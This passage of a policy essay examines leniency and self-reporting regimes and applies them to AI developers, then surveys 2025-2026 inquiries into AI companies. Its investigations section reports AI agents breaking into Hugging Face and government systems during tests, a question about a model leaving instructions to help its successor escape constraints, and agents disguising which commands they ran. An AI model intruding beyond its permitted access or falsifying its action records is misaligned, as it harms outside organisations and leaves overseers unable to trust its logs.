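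Lawyers who advise companies sometimes argue the reverse. *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025) claims that a lower risk of heavy-handed enforcement made many companies more willing to examine themselves and disclose violations. This claim is opinion rather than data, but both views could be right, because a company may confess when it expects the EPA to find the violation and to treat a confession leniently.

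Short and Toffel also found more disclosure where companies had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The earlier version of their paper found some evidence that state immunity laws helped, but no evidence that it helped to have audit privilege, which lets a company keep its internal audits out of court. If the same is true in AI, promising a lower penalty would lead to more voluntary reports than protecting a company's internal analysis of its mistakes. That protection might still help staff write down their doubts.

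### Do companies that confess improve?

Self-reporting is more valuable if the company then behaves better. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) matched facilities covered by the Clean Air Act that had disclosed a violation with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. Their sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed.

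After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than the matched facilities, or about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7. Releases fell 23% at facilities with clean records but only 7% at those with recent violations, and the smaller drop could easily be due to chance.

The EPA and state regulators also inspected facilities 17% less after the facilities disclosed. Here too, only facilities with clean records clearly benefited. Stafford also found fewer inspections, but in her data facilities with poor records benefited more. The studies cover different pollution laws, so regulators may have behaved differently.

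The published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011), reported that disclosers also improved their legal compliance. This is less convincing than the fall in accidents, because a facility that is inspected less often is less likely to be caught breaking the law. The accident figures also have a weakness, since companies report them themselves. And a company might both disclose violations and have fewer accidents because it had just hired a more careful manager, in which case the policy would explain little of the improvement.

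Short later found that companies that promised to police themselves complied better when regulators monitored them closely, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*. Companies that made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment were less likely to keep it. An authority should therefore probably keep inspecting an AI developer that confesses to a violation, at least until the developer has built up a good record.

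### The race among cartel members

Cartels are groups of competitors that secretly fix prices or share out customers. They are hard to detect from outside, but every member can prove the offence. Competition authorities exploit this by waiving the fine only for the first member to confess.

The US Justice Department had offered leniency at its own discretion since 1978 and received about one application a year. In 1993 it made leniency automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began, if the company met conditions such as full cooperation. It also protected employees who admitted their part, and allowed leniency in some cases after an investigation began. The department says applications then rose to more than one a month.

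Suppose a cartel has two members, each facing a $100 million fine and $20 million in damages to customers. If neither confesses, there is a 10% chance that the authority catches both. A member that confesses first pays only the damages. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first. Even a little distrust can then be enough to make a member confess. Ignoring the cartel's profits, confessing costs less on average once a member thinks there is more than about a 14% chance that the other will confess.

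Nathan Miller tested the 1993 programme in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009). Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so he looked at how many the department discovered over 20 years. If leniency makes cartels easier to detect, discoveries should jump when the programme begins. If it also deters companies from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall below their original level, because there are fewer to find.

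The data followed this pattern. Miller estimated from a model that leniency raised the detection rate by 62% and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59%. Suppose there were 100 cartels and the department found 10% of them a year. With a 62% higher detection rate, it would find about 16 in the first year. If the number of cartels eventually fell to 41, it would find fewer than seven a year, and anyone who looked only at the number found might think the programme had failed.

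Miller's evidence is good but indirect, because he counted discovered cartels rather than confessions. His percentages also depend on his model. Fines and international enforcement grew in the 1990s too, and could have caused some of the change.

### Did lawsuits discourage confessions?

A company that escapes its fine may still have to compensate its customers, and its confession may be their best evidence. If damages in the example above rose from $20 million to $60 million, a member would confess only if it thought the other was at least 47% likely to confess.

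European lawyers became worried about this in 2011, when the EU's Court of Justice left national judges to decide case by case whether victims could read a company's confession. In 2014 the EU adopted a directive that made it easier for victims to claim damages but also protected companies that confess. Courts can't order anyone to hand over a company's confession. A company with full immunity also normally has to compensate only its own direct and indirect customers and suppliers, while the other cartel members can be liable for all the harm the cartel caused. If these protections brought the damages in the example back down to $20 million, the threshold would return to 14%.

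Applications to the European Commission fell anyway. Ysewyn and Kahmann, two competition lawyers writing in 2018, gave these figures:

| Year | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency applications | 46 | 32 | 24 |

Private damages probably explain some of the fall of nearly half by discouraging confessions, but these three numbers can't show how much. EU countries had until the end of December 2016 to put the directive into national law, so companies could only have been reacting to lawsuits they expected or to those already possible. Companies may also have formed fewer cartels, or found it too costly to apply to several authorities at once, and 2014 may have been an unusually busy year. In 2019, the EU added protection from individual penalties for managers and staff who cooperate when their company applies for immunity.

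In the US, cartel members normally pay damages of three times the harm they cause. Since 2004, a company with leniency has paid only for the actual harm from its own sales, provided it helps the victims. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found in 2011 that total applications had barely changed, but nearly twice as many companies had successfully confessed to cartels the Justice Department didn't already know about. Those confessions are the most valuable, so the total may understate the reform's effect.

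### Racing an employee to the authority

Employees can also report a violation before the company does. Pfaff and Sanchirico mention disgruntled employees as one reason a company may fear that an internal audit will lead the regulator to a violation. Rewarding employees for reporting increases that risk.

Suppose ten employees know about a violation and each has a 1% chance per month of reporting it to the authority. If the company spends four months deciding whether to confess, there is a 33% chance that an employee reports it first. If a reward raises each employee's chance to 3% a month, that chance rises to 70%. The company could cut it to 26% by confessing within one month.

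US authorities have designed some of their rules around this race. An employee who reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days is treated as having reported to the SEC on the date of the internal report, so they can give the company a chance to act without falling behind other whistleblowers. If the company then confesses, the employee can get credit for what the company discloses. Under a Justice Department policy introduced in 2024, a company that confesses within 120 days of hearing from an internal whistleblower can still qualify for the most lenient treatment, even if the employee has already told the department. These rules give companies a good reason to investigate internal reports quickly.

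There is little evidence that whistleblower rewards make companies confess more. Berger and Lee (2022) studied the SEC's reward programme by comparing companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies already exposed under state law. The likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% in the newly exposed group. This suggests that companies feared their employees would report them, but it doesn't show that more companies confessed. Confessions could even fall if there were less fraud to confess.

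The Justice Department began offering rewards for tips about cartels and other antitrust crimes in July 2025, which may eventually provide a better test. Researchers would need to separate companies that confessed before any tip from those that confessed because an employee had already reported the violation. Companies may also respond to the rewards by telling fewer people about a violation, or by looking harder for whoever might report it.

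### Would leniency reveal a skipped test?

Skipping a promised test resembles the violations companies disclose to the EPA, because the company can check whether it kept a written commitment. But no other company is involved that might confess first, so the pressure to confess has to come from inspectors and employees.

The penalty also has to be large enough to make leniency worth having. With a 10% chance of detection, complete immunity from SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would save a developer $100,000 on average, far less than bad publicity would cost a company about to sell shares. With the same chance of detection, immunity from the AI Act's maximum fine would save a company with $5 billion in revenue $15 million on average, enough to make it at least consider reporting itself.

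Copying the EPA's policy exactly might not help much. A developer that skipped a test to launch early could still owe most of the penalty, because the regulator would not waive the part based on its profit from the early launch. The 21-day deadline could also cause trouble, because it starts when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has, or may have, occurred. If the engineer works out on 1 March that nobody ran the test, the company has until 22 March to report it, even if the engineer tells no one. This would encourage managers to find out what their engineers know. But if a manager deliberately cancelled the test in January, the company would probably have missed the deadline before the engineer noticed.

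No AI law for frontier developers seems to promise a smaller penalty to a company that reports its own violation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require incident reports but don't reduce penalties for self-reporting. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because national authorities that fine companies under the act must consider whether the company notified them of the violation. But the separate article on fines for developers of general-purpose models doesn't mention self-reporting, although it requires the Commission to take account of commitments a developer has made. Texas's 2025 AI law gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation in certain ways, such as adversarial testing. The defence depends on how the company found the violation, not on whether it reported it, and the law mostly concerns uses such as intentional discrimination.

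A developer that reports itself might still get credit under older laws. If it had misled investors about its tests, for example, the SEC and the Justice Department could both treat it more leniently.

Leniency would do less for the engineer, who has committed no offence and could still be dismissed. It would help mainly because managers who could save money by confessing early would have more reason to welcome an internal report.

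Leniency would help even less when a researcher suspects that a model is deceiving its monitors. A polluter that confesses usually knows which rule it broke, and a cartel member certainly does. A company with only a disputed suspicion has nothing definite to confess, and reporting the suspicion could start an investigation that finds other violations. An authority that wanted to hear about such suspicions would do better to promise not to use an early warning as evidence against the company or the researcher, whether or not the danger turns out to be real.

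## What have the AI investigations of 2025 and 2026 shown?

Authorities used compulsion against AI companies less often in 2025 and 2026 than the number of inquiries suggests. Most lawmakers sent letters or invitations, which companies could lawfully decline. Binding orders came mainly from a private lawsuit, the European Commission and, from October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). No authority is known to have forced an ordinary employee to testify about safety in the cases below, so these cases are better evidence of how companies respond to pressure than of how employees do.

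### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued it in 2024 over its move away from non-profit control. On 1 October 2025, before the trial, his lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, under oath. Sutskever had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but Altman returned within days.

Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for OpenAI's independent directors, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. Journalists had already described the memo using unnamed sources, so the testimony mainly added detail and a named witness. It also exposed a weakness in the memo that readers of an anonymous leak seldom learn about. Many of the examples came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and Sutskever accepted that he had relied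 on secondhand knowledge.

The testimony came almost two years after the events, and Musk's lawyers had little reason to ask about a skipped safety test unless it supported his case.

OpenAI also used the lawsuit to demand information from critics who were not parties to it. In 2025 its lawyers subpoenaed several non-profits, including Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, and the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI had asked for a list of everyone his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring, including journalists and former employees.

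Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk, and he called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Both groups denied that Musk funded them. Kwon's explanation justifies asking about funding better than it justifies demanding messages with former employees.

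Subpoenas like these are binding, but a recipient can object, and the lawyers must then ask a judge to enforce them. AIWI counts them among OpenAI's methods of identifying and deterring people who disclose information. Whatever OpenAI intended, an employee who wants to confide in a non-profit now has reason to wonder whether a court could make the non-profit hand over their messages, so a lawyer would be a safer first contact.

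### Letters from Congress

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, House Democrats sent the company 23 questions and asked for answers by 24 August. One question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Democrats were in the minority, so they could not compel an answer. OpenAI provided only some of the incident logs they wanted, a week late, according to *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (Mother Jones, 2026).

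Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chaired a subcommittee on disaster management, had more leverage. On 9 September he wrote to Altman, asking him to answer 16 questions and provide documents by 1 October (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). His request was also a letter rather than a subpoena, and no subpoena is known to have followed. When Hawley announced the inquiry, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the detailed report the company had already published, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

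Hawley had good reason to want more. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI, but they mainly examined events from 7 to 13 July and did not establish when the company first knew that its agents were misbehaving. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, Hawley complained that the researchers also could not question the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. An engineer on duty that week might be able to say when the staff knew. Without such a witness, an authority would probably have to demand the staff's messages.

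Even complete records could mislead an investigator. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had made it look as if it had run different commands from the ones it actually ran, though METR described this as small-scale. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable" (Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*). An authority that compels a company to hand over every log may therefore still need an insider to explain which ones to distrust.

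### Binding demands from regulators

The European Commission sent binding information requests in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began. Such requests and their replies are normally confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the Commission learned anything the companies would not have volunteered.

The FTC moved more gradually. It opened an investigation in the summer but did not confirm it until 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October it sent binding civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency also planned to send demands to other organisations.

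The demands covered safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and some marketing materials. One unnamed source said the FTC also planned to seek testimony from the companies' top executives (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The marketing materials could help the FTC determine whether a company had misled consumers about its testing.

At the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI that month under consumer protection laws. If the case goes ahead, the states' lawyers may be able to question OpenAI's engineers under oath, as Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever.

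### The Medicare case

The inquiry that produced the clearest admission of fault did not use compulsion. It concerned an OpenAI agent's access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The dates come mainly from Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*:

- On 18 June, the agent accessed non-public statistics during a test.
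- In August, OpenAI discovered this while reviewing past incidents after the Hugging Face attack.
- On 10 September, it notified the government by emailing a publicly available address.
- In late September, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public.
- On 6 October, Kwon apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney.

OpenAI discovered the breach in August, so only the last 10 to 40 days of the 84-day delay came after the discovery, depending on the exact date. If Australia had required notice within 15 days of discovery, OpenAI would have met the deadline had it learned of the breach on or after 26 August, but missed it by 25 days had it learned on 1 August.

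A Senate inquiry had invited Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to a hearing in Canberra on 1 October, but neither went. Both companies said the invitation had come too late, and Anthropic asked for another date, according to *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI instead sent Kwon to a separate joint committee, which had not asked for either chief executive. There is no sign that anyone compelled Kwon to attend.

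Kwon told the committee that it was "better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI would notify affected organisations immediately in future and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. He also supported mandatory reporting. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites and would have reported any within days.

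Kwon's testimony was useful, but it came after Albanese had revealed the breach. By then the company had more to gain by apologizing than by staying silent. His appearance is therefore weak evidence that an invitation would reveal something the authority did not already know.

### Willing and unwilling witnesses in New York

The day before Kwon's apology, the New York City Council heard from AI companies and some of their former employees. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). By late September, Meta had agreed to take part. Musk's company SpaceXAI did not attend even after the city subpoenaed it.

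The threat brought executives to the hearing, where they testified under oath but disclosed little. None could put a number on the risk of a catastrophe. When council members asked OpenAI's representative, Morgan Dwyer, about the safety researchers the company had dismissed, she said she had not been involved and did not know whether it had fired them for sharing information. She added that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation (Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*). OpenAI had chosen its own witness, and the council might have learned more by summoning someone who took part in the decision.

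Jacob Coxon, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, seem to have come willingly. Coxon said it was more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path, and Turner warned that the companies were building an adversary. Kokotajlo called for more transparency and slower development. All three could give these general warnings without revealing company secrets. A friendly subpoena with narrower questions might have shown whether they also knew specific facts that confidentiality agreements kept them from volunteering.

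| Case | Was there a binding order? | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's testimony, 2025 | Lawyers could compel him by subpoena | Details of his memo about Altman |
| OpenAI's subpoenas to non-profits, 2025 | Yes, but recipients could object | Mostly the dispute over the subpoenas |
| European Commission, August 2026 | Yes | Little, because replies are normally confidential |
| House Democrats, August 2026 | No | Criticism that OpenAI's answer was late and partial |
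| Hawley's inquiry, September 2026 | None known | The questions and OpenAI's reference to its own report |
| FTC, October 2026 | Yes, to OpenAI and Anthropic | The subjects of the demands |
| New York City Council, October 2026 | Threats to three companies, a subpoena to SpaceX | General answers from companies, warnings from former employees |
| Australian joint committee, October 2026 | None known | An apology and promises of faster notice |

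### Did companies become slower to volunteer?

Companies disclosed several test incidents in 2026, some before the inquiries became public and some after.

| Date | Disclosure | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI said its models had attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face had reported an attack |
| 30 July | Anthropic said its models had hacked three companies during testing | OpenAI's disclosure had drawn wide attention |
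| 5 August | Meta disclosed test incidents | Two competitors had done so |
| 10 September | OpenAI notified Australia of the Medicare breach | Hawley had written to OpenAI the day before |
| September | Google disclosed test incidents | The press had reported on them |
| Late September | OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed US government websites | Hawley's deadline was days away |

Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents before House Democrats sent their questions, while Google waited until the press forced it to. The timing of Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures could be cited as evidence that inquiries discourage voluntary reports, but OpenAI kept disclosing incidents after Congress became involved. In late September it said that its agents had accessed the websites of three federal agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to The New Indian Express'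 *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. OpenAI said the agents had reached only public information on the SEC's site.

Hawley's letter may even have led OpenAI to report the breach sooner. He asked for every incident in which its agents had compromised outside systems, and the company emailed the Australian government a day later. A company that expects to hand over a list of incidents has little to gain by hiding one of them. The timing could easily be a coincidence, though, because OpenAI had known about the breach since August and may have written the email before the letter arrived.

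The sequence cannot settle the question, partly because nobody outside the companies knows when each one discovered its incidents. Suppose a company always discloses an incident within a week of finding it. In August it finds one from June, and in October, while checking older tests, it finds one from the previous November. The delay between incident and disclosure grows from about two months to eleven, even though the company still discloses within a week of discovery. OpenAI's review of tests back to November 2025 could produce this pattern.

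It is also unclear when the companies first believed they were under investigation. The FTC opened its inquiry in the summer but confirmed it only at the end of September. If the companies knew about it in July, Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures came after an inquiry had begun. If they didn't, Google was the only one of the three to disclose after Congress or a regulator had visibly become involved, and one company's delay is weak evidence. Google may have been slower for unrelated reasons, or may have found its incidents later.

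The table also leaves out any incident a company successfully hid. A developer that disclosed all five of its incidents after 30 days would look slower than one that disclosed a single incident after 10 days and hid four.

Official counts cannot fill these gaps yet. California's first annual summaries of incident reports and employees' reports are due from January 2027. There will be no earlier year to compare them with, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. In the EU, a rise in reports by employees after August 2026 could result from their new protection against retaliation, the Commission's demands or the larger number of incidents.

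There is even less evidence about employees. The anonymous cases in AIWI's collection end in February 2026, before most of these inquiries began. More employees spoke publicly that autumn, but mainly to give general warnings. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October, two weeks before the FTC sent its demands, so if its staff reported less afterwards, fear of dismissal would explain it at least as well as fear of a subpoena.

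### What governments did next

Australia has gone furthest in turning its inquiry into rules. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review of the OpenAI breach, including one to consider making companies report safety incidents by fixed deadlines. The review also suggested considering a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian report. On 10 November the government announced that it would require frontier developers to report incidents promptly and allow independent evaluation, and that a new regulator would enforce these requirements.

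The joint committee that heard Kwon then proposed a safeguard for companies that comply. Regulators could not penalise a company using information it was required to report about possible unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate independently and punish it on other evidence (Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026)). The safeguard resembles use immunity and would bring Australia closer to Denmark's treatment of aviation reports. It would have removed one reason for a company in OpenAI's position in August to delay the email. But a company that feared the proposed criminal offence might still hesitate unless the protection also covered prosecutions.

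None of this was law by early December. The committee's 46 recommendations need further action from the government or parliament. The protection would cover reports by companies but not by employees.

In the UK, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from AI developers and former employees. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the former employees described contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns, while the developers said they would not release unsafe models. The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, called for mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses, and listed weak protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in the law. Witnesses who testified voluntarily helped make the case for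 requiring companies to report.

The Democrats who could only send OpenAI questions in August will control US House committees from January 2027. They could then subpoena the missing incident logs they had asked for. They could also subpoena the engineers who wrote those logs to testify, which would be the first real test of how AI employees respond when Congress compels a colleague to speak.
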